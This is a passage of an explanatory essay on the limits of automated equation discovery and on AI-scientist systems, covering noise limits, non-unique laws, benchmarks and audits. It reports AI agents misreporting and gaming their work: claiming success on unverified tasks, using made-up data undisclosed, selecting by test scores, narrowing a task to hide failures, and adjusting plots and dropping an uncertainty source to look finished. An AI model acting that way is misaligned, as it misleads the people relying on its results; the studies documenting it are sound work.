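The arithmetic alone doesn't justify that conclusion, because a 5% threshold is far too lenient for a search of this size. Three more rounds of testing would leave about one pair. A single test would also work with a threshold of 10⁻¹³, which is needed to keep the chance of even one false pair below 5%. With 100 readings of each variable, a pair would then need a correlation of about 0.65 to pass, compared with 0.2 at the usual threshold. Scoring by description length has a similar effect, since naming one pair out of 5 × 10¹¹ adds about 27 to the score.

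Data can screen out coincidental relationships, provided that someone counts every candidate the program tried. But the strict threshold this requires also rejects weak but real relationships. A true correlation of 0.4 would usually miss the threshold with fewer than 300 readings, and according to the article, there are often too few data for repeated testing.

### A noise limit for every method

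Noise can prevent a program from identifying the true formula, even when the program considers it. In *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022) worked out how much noise this takes. They used the Bayesian machine scientist developed by coauthors Guimerà and Sales-Pardo.

Researchers chose a formula, calculated its value at random points, added Gaussian noise and gave the readings to a program that searches for equations. They counted the formula as learnable if no other formula had a shorter description length. With 100 readings from one of their formulas, the program always recovered it at low noise. Once the noise reached about 0.6, other formulas had shorter description lengths for some sets of readings, and above 2 this happened for nearly all of them. At still higher noise, the formula with the shortest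 description length was usually trivial, such as a constant.

To estimate where the change happens, Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues compared the true formula with a constant. The true formula fits better, but the constant is cheaper to state. The two tie when

(N/2)·ln(1 + ⟨δ²⟩/s²) = Δ + ((k − 1)/2)·ln N

The left side is the true formula's advantage in fit, and the right side is its extra cost. For large N this gives

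s ≈ √( ⟨δ²⟩N / (2Δ + (k − 1) ln N) )

The symbols have these meanings:

- s is the noise limit, the standard deviation of the noise at which the tie occurs.
- N is the number of readings.
- ⟨δ²⟩ is the variance of the true formula's values over the range of the readings, or the mean squared amount by which the best constant misses them.
- k is the number of constants in the true formula.
- Δ is the extra prior cost of the true formula, the difference between its −ln p(m) and that of the constant.

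If ⟨δ²⟩ = 1, k = 3 and Δ = 5, the noise limit is √(100/19.2), or about 2.3, with 100 readings and √(400/22.0), or about 4.3, with 400. Quadrupling the readings therefore nearly doubles the limit. The limit keeps rising with N, so in principle enough readings will always reveal the true formula.

The estimate is slightly optimistic, because a formula of intermediate complexity may overtake the true one before the constant does. In the team's tests, the estimate was close to the actual change. Above the limit, a program could still find the true formula by luck, but the readings would give no reason to prefer it.

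Background knowledge affects the limit through Δ. If known science made the true formula as plausible in advance as the constant, Δ would be zero, and the limit for 100 readings would rise from 2.3 to 3.3. This makes the argument for prior constraints more precise by showing how they can make up for some missing data.

Above the limit, the wrong formula may still predict about as well as the true one. Suppose ⟨δ²⟩ is 1 and the noise is 5. The true formula's typical error on new readings is 5, since no formula can predict the noise, and the constant's is √(25 + 1), or about 5.1. A 2% difference is easy to miss in held-out data. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues found that their program's predictions were close to optimal at low noise, where it found the true formula, and again at high noise, where it did not. The predictions were furthest from optimal near the limit.

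A low held-out error is therefore poor evidence that a formula is true when the data are noisy. With clean data, though, finding the true formula improves predictions. The Bayesian program's error kept falling as the noise decreased, while neural networks trained on the same readings stopped improving below a certain noise level because they had to interpolate between readings.

### Several laws for the same perfect data

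Removing all the noise doesn't always settle the matter either. A cup of coffee that starts at 90 °C in a room at 20 °C obeys Newton's law, dT/dt = −0.05(T − 20). It also obeys

dT/dt = −3.5e^(−0.05t)

In Newton's law the rate of cooling depends on the coffee's temperature, but in the second equation it depends only on the time since the coffee was poured. Any number of perfect readings from this cup will fit both equations. A second cup that starts at 60 °C would distinguish them immediately, because Newton's law predicts that it will cool at first by 2 °C a minute, while the other equation predicts 3.5 °C a minute.

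Scholl, Bacho and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations*, worked out when this happens. Suppose that the quantities in the data always satisfy some extra relation H = 0. Anyone can add H to the true law and get another law that fits equally well. For example, the wave u = sin(x + t) obeys u_t = u_x, where the subscripts stand for the rates of change of u with time and with position. For this wave u² + u_x² is always 1, so it also obeys

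u_t = u_x + u² + u_x² − 1

This is the same identity, sin² + cos² = 1, that produced meaningless conservation laws in Schmidt and Lipson's searches.

Choosing the shortest formula would work here, but it can also fail. The Korteweg–De Vries equation describes waves in shallow water, and one of its solutions is a single hump that travels at a steady speed c without changing shape. Any such hump also obeys u_t = −c·u_x, which is much shorter, so a program that favors short formulas would probably return that equation if its data contained only one hump. A recording of two humps of different heights would rule out the shorter equation, because it allows only one speed, whereas in the Korteweg–De Vries equation a hump twice as tall travels twice as fast.

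The more kinds of formula a program may use, the more formulas other than the true law will fit the data. Scholl and colleagues prove that if the law may be any smooth function, the data determine it only when they come arbitrarily close to every possible combination of values, which real data never do. Restricting the allowed functions helps a great deal. For example, if the rate at which a cup of coffee cools may depend only on its temperature, and only through ordinary functions such as powers and exponentials, data from one cooling cup are enough to determine the law. But this restriction excludes time from the equation before any data are considered.

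Scholl and colleagues also provide a numerical test that looks for such extra relations in the data. On the wave e^(x−3t), where u and u_x are equal, small errors in the computed rates hid the relation until the team computed them more accurately. Hauger and Scholl (2024), in *Robust identifiability for symbolic recovery of differential equations*, extended the test to noisy data. Their version also identifies when there is too much noise to tell whether the law is unique.

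When several quantities interact, the starting conditions affect whether data can single out the right equation. Suppose that dx/dt = x and dy/dt = ax + y. If x starts at zero, it stays there, so the readings are the same whether a is 1 or 5. Pan and Bölcskei (2026), in *Recovering Governing Equations from Solution Data*, prove that runs from d starting points are always enough to identify a linear system of d quantities like this one, as long as none of the points is a linear combination of the others. With fewer starting points, some pairs of different systems produce identical readings. Nonlinear laws pose a further problem, because two of them may differ only at values that no run reaches.

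A planet on a circular orbit stays at one distance from its star, so its motion reveals the force only at that distance. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (2026) considers two equally plausible laws in this situation. Choosing between them takes one bit of information, and the circular orbit supplies none of it, whatever algorithm analyses the data. Releasing the planet so that its distance from the star varies could supply that information.

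Known science can also restore uniqueness. Holler and Morina (2024), in *On uniqueness in structured model learning*, study programs that keep an approximately correct physical model and learn only the missing parts. They prove for a large class of equations that complete, noiseless measurements can determine those parts. The result still relies on a penalty to choose among the solutions that fit, so uniqueness depends partly on a stated preference.

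### Accurate orbits and false laws of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a system that predicts very well has also learned the law behind its data. They simulated ten million solar systems using Newton's laws, then trained a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, to predict each planet's next position from the earlier ones.

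On new solar systems, the transformer's predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Planets move so little between readings that repeating the last position would score above 0.99, but the transformer's mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than this baseline's. The transformer could also predict long stretches of an orbit accurately.

Next they trained the transformer further, on examples of the force between a planet and its star, and ran PySR on its predictions for other orbits. The correct answer was Newton's law, F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all of them wrong. Two of them were

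F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁))

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

In the first formula, gravity does not depend on distance. In the second, the force rises and falls as the distance grows and is sometimes negative, which is impossible for the strength of a force.

PySR could find the right law. When Vafa and colleagues replaced the transformer with a simple program that looked up similar cases using the true masses, positions and velocities, PySR recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

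They conclude that the transformer behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. The five formulas are weak evidence for that, because the transformer's force predictions were poor and PySR can easily return a different formula each time it fits predictions with large errors. The result is better evidence that the transformer learned to predict orbits almost perfectly without learning a law of gravity it could apply to a new task.

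A planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit, so positions alone can't reveal the force on it. To keep the task fair, Vafa and colleagues included two true forces from each test orbit in the training examples. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions depend on both masses. PySR then returned F ∝ m₁/e^r, which weakens with distance but omits the second mass.

The transformer probably did not need Newton's law, because someone who knows the earlier part of an ellipse can continue it without knowing what causes it. Similarly, networks trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello nearly always proposed a legal next move. When Vafa and colleagues trained one to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the reconstructed board frequently allowed the same moves as the real one. By contrast, the team that recovered Newton's law of gravity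 from real orbits had built his second and third laws into its network.

In an appendix, Vafa and colleagues describe a small experiment with three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each model received 450 positions from each of five solar systems, with the true force at ten of them, and had to predict the rest. The prompt described a planet orbiting the sun but didn't mention that the numbers were forces. The masses in each system were constant, so the force multiplied by the squared distance was the same at all ten positions. Most of the predictions were still poor. PySR fitted simpler formulas to them than to the transformer's predictions, but the researchers treat these formulas, too, as signs of failure. Newer models may well do better.

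### Memorised formulas

If the prompt had included the word "force", a language model could have written down Newton's law without using any of the data. A memorised formula is hard to distinguish from a discovery because it is short, fits held-out data and, if the textbook law applies, extrapolates well.

Memory makes discovery programs hard to test, and it can also mislead users when the data are noisy, because the answer then depends mostly on which equations the program favoured beforehand. The Bayesian machine scientist returns a constant in such cases, but a language model may return an equation memorised from a textbook. Suppose the coffee also loses heat through evaporation, but the thermometer is too imprecise to show it. A language model might return Newton's law of cooling, and the user might wrongly conclude that the data had ruled out evaporation.

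*LLM-SRBench* makes recitation harder in two ways. For 111 of its problems, its creators took a known physics equation and solved it for a different variable. Treated like this, the coffee law would become

t = (1/k)·ln((S − R)/(T − R))

which gives the time at which the coffee reaches temperature T. They left out any problem that a language model could solve without data. The other 128 problems combine familiar terms with invented ones. For example, the equation for a chemical reaction might contain the usual −kA, where A is a concentration, and an unfamiliar term such as kA²/(1 + βA⁴). Two specialists checked that the problems were plausible.

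The benchmark includes a control in which language models had to give the equation without seeing any data. GPT-4o-mini found the right form for 7% of the rearranged equations and for almost none of those with invented terms. With data, the best system found 31.5% of the rearranged equations. For equations with invented terms, the best results ranged from 10% in physics to 28% in materials science.

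Accurate predictions were much more common than correct equations. These are the results for LLM-SR with the language model Llama-3.1-8B on the problems with invented terms:

| Field | Every test prediction within 10% | Right form of equation |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 67% of problems | 8% |
| Biology | 58% | 25% |
| Physics | 34% | 7% |
| Materials science | 88% | 4% |

GPT-4o judged whether each equation had the right form, ignoring the values of the constants, and agreed with human judges in about 95% of sampled cases. Every method made larger errors outside the range of its training data, but the methods that found the right form more often tended to extrapolate better. Testing a formula outside that range can therefore reveal mistakes that don't show up on ordinary held-out data.

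The language models in this comparison are small and old. More recently, *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) reports that each method it tested found the right formula for fewer than 10% of the 128 problems with invented terms. SR-Scientist's 63.6% isn't comparable because it measures how often predictions were accurate.

ERBench gives entrants only numbers from 1,000 secret formulas, so a language model has no description from which to guess the law. It also shuffles the order of the problems, readings and variables, and gives entrants only overall scores. The benchmark counts a formula as recovered even if it is off by an added constant or a constant factor, but the best score in its 2026 comparison is PySR's 29%.

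Most of the failures on ERBench seem to come from the search rather than a lack of information. In a separate test on published physics formulas, PySR recovered nearly all formulas with one to three operations and almost none with more than 13. Kahlmeyer and colleagues identify formula complexity as the main obstacle, ahead of moderate noise or a shortage of readings. A program that systematically works through short formulas found all 40 physics formulas it was tested on, from as few as five readings per variable. Better programs and faster computers can therefore raise these scores, but they can't overcome the noise limit or choose between two laws that fit the same perfect data.

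The choice of readings can also affect the search itself. Kahlmeyer and colleagues tested three neural networks that had learned from examples to turn readings into formulas. The networks could recover x² from readings in the range they had trained on, but their success rate fell sharply when the range was shifted.

### More readings, better readings and interventions

More readings of the same kind can eliminate coincidences and raise the noise limit, but doubling that limit takes more than four times as many readings.

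Choosing readings better often helps more than taking more of them. The calculation behind the noise limit works for any rival formula if ⟨δ²⟩ measures how far that rival is from the true one. The best straight line typically misses the coffee's true cooling curve by 0.14 °C over the first five minutes and by about 3.6 °C over 35 minutes. Waiting the extra half hour therefore raises the noise limit about 25-fold. Getting the same improvement from the first five minutes alone would take at least 600 times as many readings.

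Measurements under new conditions can also distinguish between laws that fit repeated measurements under the old conditions equally well. If a café always pours its coffee at 90 °C, even records of a million cups won't show whether the cooling rate depends on the coffee's temperature or on the time since pouring. Measuring one cup poured at 60 °C would show which it is. Sometimes the conditions vary naturally. Astronomers can't move a planet, but they can watch a comet whose distance from the sun changes greatly during its orbit.

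Interventions, in which the experimenter deliberately sets a condition, are most valuable for dealing with confounders. Old records could correct the false formula about glazed cups only if some of those cups had stood away from the window and someone had recorded their positions. Placing the cups at random can correct it even without that record.

The case for trusting data and simplicity is therefore strongest when an experimenter can vary the conditions and measure the result precisely. It is much weaker when a program receives a finished table of data, as most equation-discovery programs do. Even experiments can only distinguish laws that make different predictions under conditions someone can create. If two formulas agree under all those conditions, an engineer working within them can use either, but a scientist who wants to know which is true has to rely on theory or simplicity.

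## Do AI-scientist systems catch their own errors?

An AI-scientist system can order experiments as well as analyse data, so it could test candidate laws with a new experiment and discard any that fail. The four views differ on whether such systems look for tests that could prove them wrong. If they do, people can leave most of the checking to them. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) gives one reason to doubt it. It describes an agent that reported success on all eight of its tasks when none of the results had passed verification. The agent's reports matched the verification results only when the software around it enforced the checks.

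### Four methodological faults

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two systems for four faults that are also common in human research: choosing easy benchmarks, data leakage, misuse of metrics and post-hoc selection. The systems were Agent Laboratory, which the chipmaker AMD developed with Johns Hopkins University (Undark, *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research*), and The AI Scientist v2, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI. Both used their default language models, except that OpenAI's o3-mini replaced The AI Scientist v2's discontinued coding model.

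To rule out memorised answers, Luo and colleagues invented a puzzle in which a hidden rule determines whether a row of coloured shapes is labelled "accept" or "reject". For example, the rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. The systems had to develop a machine-learning method that learns the rule from examples, test that method and write a paper.

Luo and colleagues tested how the systems choose benchmarks by asking each one to pick four from a list of 20 versions of the puzzle, given under coded names and in random order. The list also showed the best accuracy so far on each version, which was higher for the easier ones. Agent Laboratory made a choice in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82% of those it picked the first four on the list. The AI Scientist v2 preferred easy versions, with 47% of its choices coming from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared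 with 18% when the list did not show the best accuracies.

The test for data leakage used datasets with 20% or 30% of the labels flipped at random. Even someone who knew the rule would score only about 80% or 70% on them, so a much higher score meant that something had gone wrong. Neither system trained on the test data in any of its 20 runs. But The AI Scientist v2 exceeded the limit in five runs, reporting 100% in three of them. It had used only part of the supplied data or made up its own, and its papers sometimes didn't mention this. Agent Laboratory also used partial or made-up data in two runs and disclosed neither. One of those two scored only 66%, so the problem couldn't be detected from the score alone.

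The third test offered two equally valid measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to rows with many different shapes and the other to rows with many colours. Luo and colleagues mislabelled some of the test rows so that one measure would look worse than the other. When the prompt listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it looked worse. When the colour measure came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist v2 reported both in 22 of 40 runs, and in 16 it reported neither and used other measures. This looks more like carelessness than cheating, but a reader of the resulting paper would not know that the order of the measures in the prompt had determined which one was reported.

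The clearest failure was post-hoc selection. Both systems score several finished experiments and continue with the best one, and the scoring step has access to the test results. Luo and colleagues took 20 projects with five experiments each, ranked from best to worst on every score, and then reversed only the test scores. A sound procedure would still choose the same experiment, because test results should not affect the choice.

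| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Some of this change could be reasonable caution, because a method that does well in validation and badly on the test looks faulty. But The AI Scientist v2 chose the method with the opposite pattern, which looks just as faulty, about half the time.

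Choosing a method by its test score makes useless methods look good, much like reporting only the best of many statistical tests. If 100 methods guess at random on 500 yes-or-no items, the best will typically score about 56%. A reader who sees only that score could mistake it for real skill, even if the items were held out.

### Detecting the faults from the paper or from the logs

Luo and colleagues then asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to find the faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. Where a fault was rare, they inserted it by hand and changed the logs to match.

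| Fault | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy from the paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Gemini did no better than chance when it was given only the paper. This is strong evidence that journals need the logs and code, as Luo and colleagues recommend. The evidence that a language model can do the auditing is weaker. Given the logs and code as well, Gemini caught 78% of the faulty projects but also flagged 30% of the sound ones. If 100 of 1,000 submitted papers had a fault, it would flag about 78 of those and 270 of the other 900, so fewer than a quarter of its warnings would be right. Editors could use the warnings to decide which papers to examine more closely, but not to reject them.

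The quality of the records also matters. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) reports that auditing agents were less accurate on other systems' less structured records than on those of its own system, which records where each result came from. The drop was larger with some language models than with others. *LeakBench* (2026) finds that agents building clinical risk models tend to drift towards leakage when they seek a high score. Leakage here is the use of information that a doctor would not yet have when making the prediction. The paper's automated check therefore fails any model whose data have no recorded origin.

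### An exact checker for a water-wave formula

Those systems had no program that could check whether their conclusions were true. *How AI Agents Discover Scientific Equations* (Zhou, Wadekar and Zaldarriaga, 2026) studies a problem that has one. When waves on deep water meet, they can exchange energy, and physicists want a formula for the strength of the interaction among any number of waves. An existing calculation gives the exact strength for any allowed set of frequencies, but it returns only a number, not a formula.

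The difficulty is that different formulas apply in different regions. The function |x − y| is a simple example, since it equals x − y when x is larger and y − x when y is larger. For five waves, let U be the smaller squared frequency of the two waves whose wavenumbers point left, and let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the squared frequencies of the other three. If x₃ is larger than U, the strength is a common factor times

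U² − (U − x₁)₊² − (U − x₂)₊² + (U − x₁ − x₂)₊²

where the plus sign after a bracket means that the bracket counts as zero when it is negative. If U is smaller than every x, only U² remains. As x₁ or x₂ falls below U, the other terms switch on one at a time. With seven waves, the formula has 32 such terms.

Researchers had found the complete formula in March 2026 by working with a Claude agent over several prompts. It was still unpublished when Zhou and colleagues ran their tests, so the agents could not recall it. Zhou and colleagues gave the problem and the exact checker to six agent configurations: two settings of Claude Opus 4.8, two versions of OpenAI's Codex (5.4 and 5.5), DeepSeek v4 pro and Fugu ultra. Each configuration ran once with each of three prompts. One prompt included a true hint that different polynomials apply in different regions. Another included a false hint that a single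 ratio of polynomials applies everywhere, along with advice to avoid frequencies near the boundaries. The third gave no hint.

| Prompt | Complete formula | Nearly complete formula | Formula for one region | No correct formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True hint | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| False hint | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| No hint | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

Fifteen of the 18 runs therefore found a formula that works in at least one region, but only four found the complete one, all with the true hint. This supports building known science into the search, because successes rose from none in six runs to four when the prompt included one correct sentence about the form of the answer. However, the prompts also gave different advice about which frequencies to test, so the hint may not explain the whole improvement.

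The false hint did less damage than it might have, because the agents with no hint also failed to find the complete formula. Some agents dropped the false hint when exact calculations contradicted it, but others kept fitting ratios of polynomials that the checker had already refuted.

### How average error hid the gaps

All the agents could check any formula exactly, so it may seem strange that they accepted wrong ones. The trouble was that each agent also chose where to check. Without a hint, Codex 5.5 found a formula like the one above but left out the rule that negative brackets count as zero. Suppose the left-pointing waves have frequencies 4 and −5.1 and the others have 3, 3 and −4.9, which is an allowed combination. Then U is 16, and x₁ and x₂ are both 9. The true formula gives

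256 − 49 − 49 + 0 = 158

The last bracket is 16 − 9 − 9 = −2, which should count as zero, but Codex's formula squares it, for a total of 162. The two formulas differ only when x₁ and x₂ are each below U but add up to more than U, and none of Codex's 20 test points met that condition.

An average error would hardly show such a gap. If one test point in a hundred is off by 4 and the rest are exact, the average error is 0.04, on values in the hundreds. Zhou and colleagues also compared the agents' formulas on 250 new points with eight waves. Codex's formula had an average error about 500 times smaller than the best formula for one region, so Codex's formula would look nearly right in a ranking by average error.

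More testing of the same kind didn't help. Fugu left one wave out of its formula, but the formula passed 500 random tests for each number of waves from four to eight because the sampling routine rarely produced a case where that wave mattered. One of the Claude agents tested a formula on 233 points and found six failures. The task was to cover every allowed frequency, but instead of repairing the formula, the agent reported only the formula for the simplest region and called that region the physically relevant one.

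PySR and four other equation-search programs, including LLM-SR, also failed to find the five-wave formula from a fixed table of data. They choose formulas mainly by average error, so adding a term that matters only in a rarely sampled region does little to improve a formula's ranking. The two programs that use a language model still failed with a stronger one. An agent can instead examine a single failure and look for what is special about it, but most of the single agents did not make full use of this advantage.

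### Teams with a separate checking role

Zhou and colleagues then gave the checking to a different agent. In each team, two "student" agents worked on the formula from different directions. A lead agent wrote its own code and tested their proposals in regions the students had not used to build them. Each failed test became a task for the next round.

In both trials, the team found the complete formula without a hint. The Claude Opus 4.8 agents took two rounds, and the Codex 5.5 agents took three. In the Claude trial, the lead agent checked 142 points, 95 of them outside the simplest region. Each team's lead and student agents used the same language model, so finding the gaps didn't require a second model. It may have been enough that the agent choosing the test points had not built the formula.

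But the teams also used more computation than the single agents, and Zhou and colleagues caution that they can't tell which part of the setup caused the improvement. Two successes are too few to estimate a success rate. A fairer test would give a single agent the same computing budget and run each setup many times.

On a harder version of the problem, with six waves and no known formula, the researchers tried four arrangements of agents once each. A single agent tested its answer at seven points, none near a boundary, and returned an expression that still did not show where the formula changes. A lead agent with one student found correct formulas for two regions, but both failed at all 30 points tested in a third. The two teams with two students found a complete formula, which passed 140 exact tests in 58 regions, although nobody has proved it. One of these teams also had a dedicated verifier,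 which found errors in the fifth and seventh rounds, but the team's lead agent ignored an instruction to leave the checking to the verifier and ran 5,733 tests of its own.

### Evidence that contradicts the explanation

A wave formula can be checked against the exact value, but most scientific claims also include an explanation, which can be wrong even when the numbers are right. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, looked for such cases in 20 runs of Claude Opus 4.6 on a simulated particle detector in ice. The task was to distinguish muons from electrons by when their light arrives.

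In five of the runs, the prompt contained a false statement about which particle produces more early light. All five agents measured the early light, found the opposite and rejected the statement. But one then chose a different measure, the spread of arrival times. It justified this choice by claiming that a muon's light naturally spreads over 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although its own table gave 6.7 nanoseconds at a distance of ten metres.

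Eulig found four runs of this kind among the 20, and three more among eight runs of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. He suggests using an agent's explanation to make a prediction for conditions the agent did not use as support, then checking that prediction against the simulator. This check caught four of the seven cases. Eulig found the other three only because he already knew a better measure. He classified the runs alone and designed the checks afterwards, so the results show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

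*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 25,000 runs in eight fields, using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. In one task, an agent had to identify unknown metals in a solution by adding chemicals and watching what happened. The researchers used a language model to label each step in a sample of the written records. In 68% of these records, the agent collected evidence but didn't use it. The agent revised a belief because a result contradicted it in only 26%.

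The agents left evidence unused most often in routine tasks (82% of records), which they performed best, and least often in tasks that required them to test hypotheses (60%), so an unused result is not always a mistake. A model may also take evidence into account without writing that down. More worryingly, in the two hardest fields, the chance that an agent would succeed in every repeated run fell below 5% within four to six attempts.

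Agents seem to revise their beliefs more readily when the task forces them to confront a contradiction. Eulig's prompt told the agents to measure the quantity that the false statement described. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) reports that an agent with an ordinary planning method moved from hypotheses to tests and evidence without stating a belief and updating it. A protocol that tied every change of belief to a specific piece of evidence made the agent do both. The agent still chose its own probabilities, so the protocol makes a bad judgement easier to find but doesn't prevent it. According to *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), current systems typically rank hypotheses by rules of thumb or experimental scores instead of updating their probabilities. POPPER comes closer to such updating because it multiplies the evidence from successive tests.

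### Kosmos and Sakana's AI Scientist

Interpretation was also the weakest part of Kosmos, a system that Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) developed to find patterns in scientific datasets. Kosmos runs for up to 12 hours. In an average run it executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers, and it cites either code or a paper for every statement in its reports. Mitchener and colleagues asked scientists to confirm or refute 102 statements from three reports without seeing the supporting code or citations.

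| Type of statement | Accurate |
|---|---|
| Based on data analysis | 85.5% |
| Based on the literature | 82.1% |
| Synthesis of the two | 57.9% |
| All | 79.4% |

Judging from the percentages, only 19 statements were syntheses and 11 of those were accurate, so the true accuracy rate for syntheses could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. The developers also chose the three reports. Still, the result matters because readers are most likely to remember and act on the synthesis.

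In one of the Kosmos studies, the system drew an unsupported conclusion from a sound analysis. Using measurements of cooled mouse brains, Kosmos reproduced almost exactly an unpublished finding that the brains seemed to be recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA. It then ruled out the alternative that the brains were making these substances from scratch. But the data gave only the amount of each substance at one moment, and Mitchener and colleagues point out that distinguishing the two explanations would require measurements over time.

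An early version of Sakana's AI Scientist had more basic problems. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) used it with GPT-4o to research ways to save energy in recommendation software. Five of its 12 experiments failed because of coding errors, and four of the seven resulting manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers. In one experiment, the system was supposed to compare four settings but used the same one throughout, then reported a gain in accuracy that the method cannot produce.

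The system's built-in reviewer recommended rejecting all seven manuscripts, but it objected to lesser problems, such as the use of a single dataset, and missed the most serious ones. It also rejected nine out of ten human-written papers, including four of the five that a conference had accepted, so a rejection provides little information about any particular paper.

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026), published in *Nature* by Sakana's own team, describes a later version of the system. The team submitted three papers written by the system to a conference workshop that accepted 70% of submissions, and one scored high enough for acceptance. This did not test whether the system could screen its own work, because people had selected the three papers from a larger output, partly by checking that the code did what the idea required. Lu and colleagues list incorrect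 implementations of the main idea among the system's common failures.

A new automated reviewer agreed with a conference's decisions on 2025 papers about as well as human reviewers had agreed with each other in an earlier experiment, with a balanced accuracy of 66% in both cases. But the automated reviewer would have accepted 52% of the papers the conference rejected, compared with 17% for the human reviewers, who were more likely to turn down good papers. Accepting too many papers is the worse fault in a program meant to stop bad research.

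### A literature without null results

A system can also take in errors from what it reads. Scientists are more likely to publish positive results than null results, where a test found no effect. Suppose researchers test 100 ideas, ten of which are right. Their tests detect eight of the ten and give false positives for about 4.5 of the other 90. If they publish every positive result but only a tenth of the null ones, the literature will contain about 12.5 positive results and 9 null results. Someone who relied on it would conclude that such ideas work 59% of the time, although only 12.5% of the tests were positive and only 10% of the ideas were right.

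In *Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan argues that AI-scientist systems amplify the literature's bias toward positive results in three stages. The system retrieves papers that mostly report success, generates hypotheses that resemble them, and scores the results with an automated evaluator whose standards come from the same literature. Chauhan calls a field's shortage of null results its null result gap, and estimates it at about 0.60 in drug discovery, 0.56 in psychology and 0.35 in cancer biology. He estimates that the three stages together could multiply the bias by 2.18. This is a rough calculation that assumes each stage increases the bias by about 30%, not a measurement of any working system.

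The direction of the effect is easier to believe than its size. Kosmos cannot find an unpublished failed experiment by reading 1,500 papers. The scientists who checked its statements against the literature could not have noticed the omission either, because the result was not there to find. Post-hoc selection adds to the problem, since a system that reports only its best run produces another positive paper and no record of the failures.

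Chauhan recommends databases of null results, evaluations that account for retracted papers, and disclosure of the models' training texts. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, an account of four attempts at autonomous research with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Code, also recommends keeping records of failed attempts. Three of the four failed, and the agents sometimes described meaningless output as a successful test of the hypothesis. The fourth became a paper about why a method did not work, and a conference for AI-written research accepted it. The successful Sakana paper also reported a negative result, at a workshop devoted to such results. Automated systems can therefore help reduce the shortage of published negative results if someone gives them an incentive to report failures.

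### Newer language models

Stronger language models have appeared since these tests, so current systems probably fail less often. Lu and colleagues found that The AI Scientist's papers scored higher with each generation of models, although the scores came from their own lenient reviewer. Ríos-García and colleagues estimate that the language model's reasoning ability accounted for 41% of the explained variation in success and the surrounding software for only 1.5%, which suggests that better models will help more than better prompts.

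The water-wave study used the most recent models named here, with mixed results. With the true hint, Codex 5.5 found the complete formula and Codex 5.4 did not, though each had only one attempt. Without a hint, even the strongest single agents stopped too early. They made few elementary coding errors like those Beel and colleagues found, but their remaining mistakes were harder to see because the formulas were almost right.

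A remedy that works for one model may fail for another. Eulig tried a five-step prompt to get agents to challenge their own conclusions. With this prompt, the agent defended a wrong explanation in none of the five Claude runs but in both Gemini runs.

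## Do human experts catch what the systems miss?

Mistakes that are almost right are hard to notice without knowing the subject, so supporters of expert judgement expect specialists to catch them. Supporters of automated checking reply that people overlook too much and work too slowly. In two well-documented cases, specialists found serious errors that an AI system had made and then accepted.

### A physics paper that looked finished

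In *Vibe physics* (2026), the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz describes guiding Claude Opus 4.5 through a research calculation in the last two weeks of December 2025. The calculation concerned the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles from an electron-positron collision. The aim was to correct the prediction at a point in the C-parameter's distribution where the usual approximations fail. Schwartz chose a problem he was confident he could solve himself. He allowed himself only text prompts, so the AI systems did all the calculations.

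After three days Claude had a 20-page draft with plots that agreed with a simulation. When Schwartz read it closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match instead of looking for the underlying errors. He had it make corrections for a couple more days, until it found nothing more to fix no matter how he asked.

Claude then produced a plot with an uncertainty band, which shows how far off a prediction might be. Schwartz had told it to combine three sources of uncertainty, but Claude had dropped one because it seemed too large, then altered the curve to make it smoother. If, for example, the sources were independent and contributed 6%, 3% and 2%, the full band would be √(36 + 9 + 4) = 7%, but without the largest source it would be √(9 + 4) = 3.6%. A narrow, smooth band looks like a good result, so a reader would have no reason to question it.

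The worst error was in the central formula, on which all the later results depended. Claude had taken it from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz missed the error at first, and he needed hours to confirm that the formula was the problem. Once he told Claude which part to derive again, it corrected the formula and recalculated what followed.

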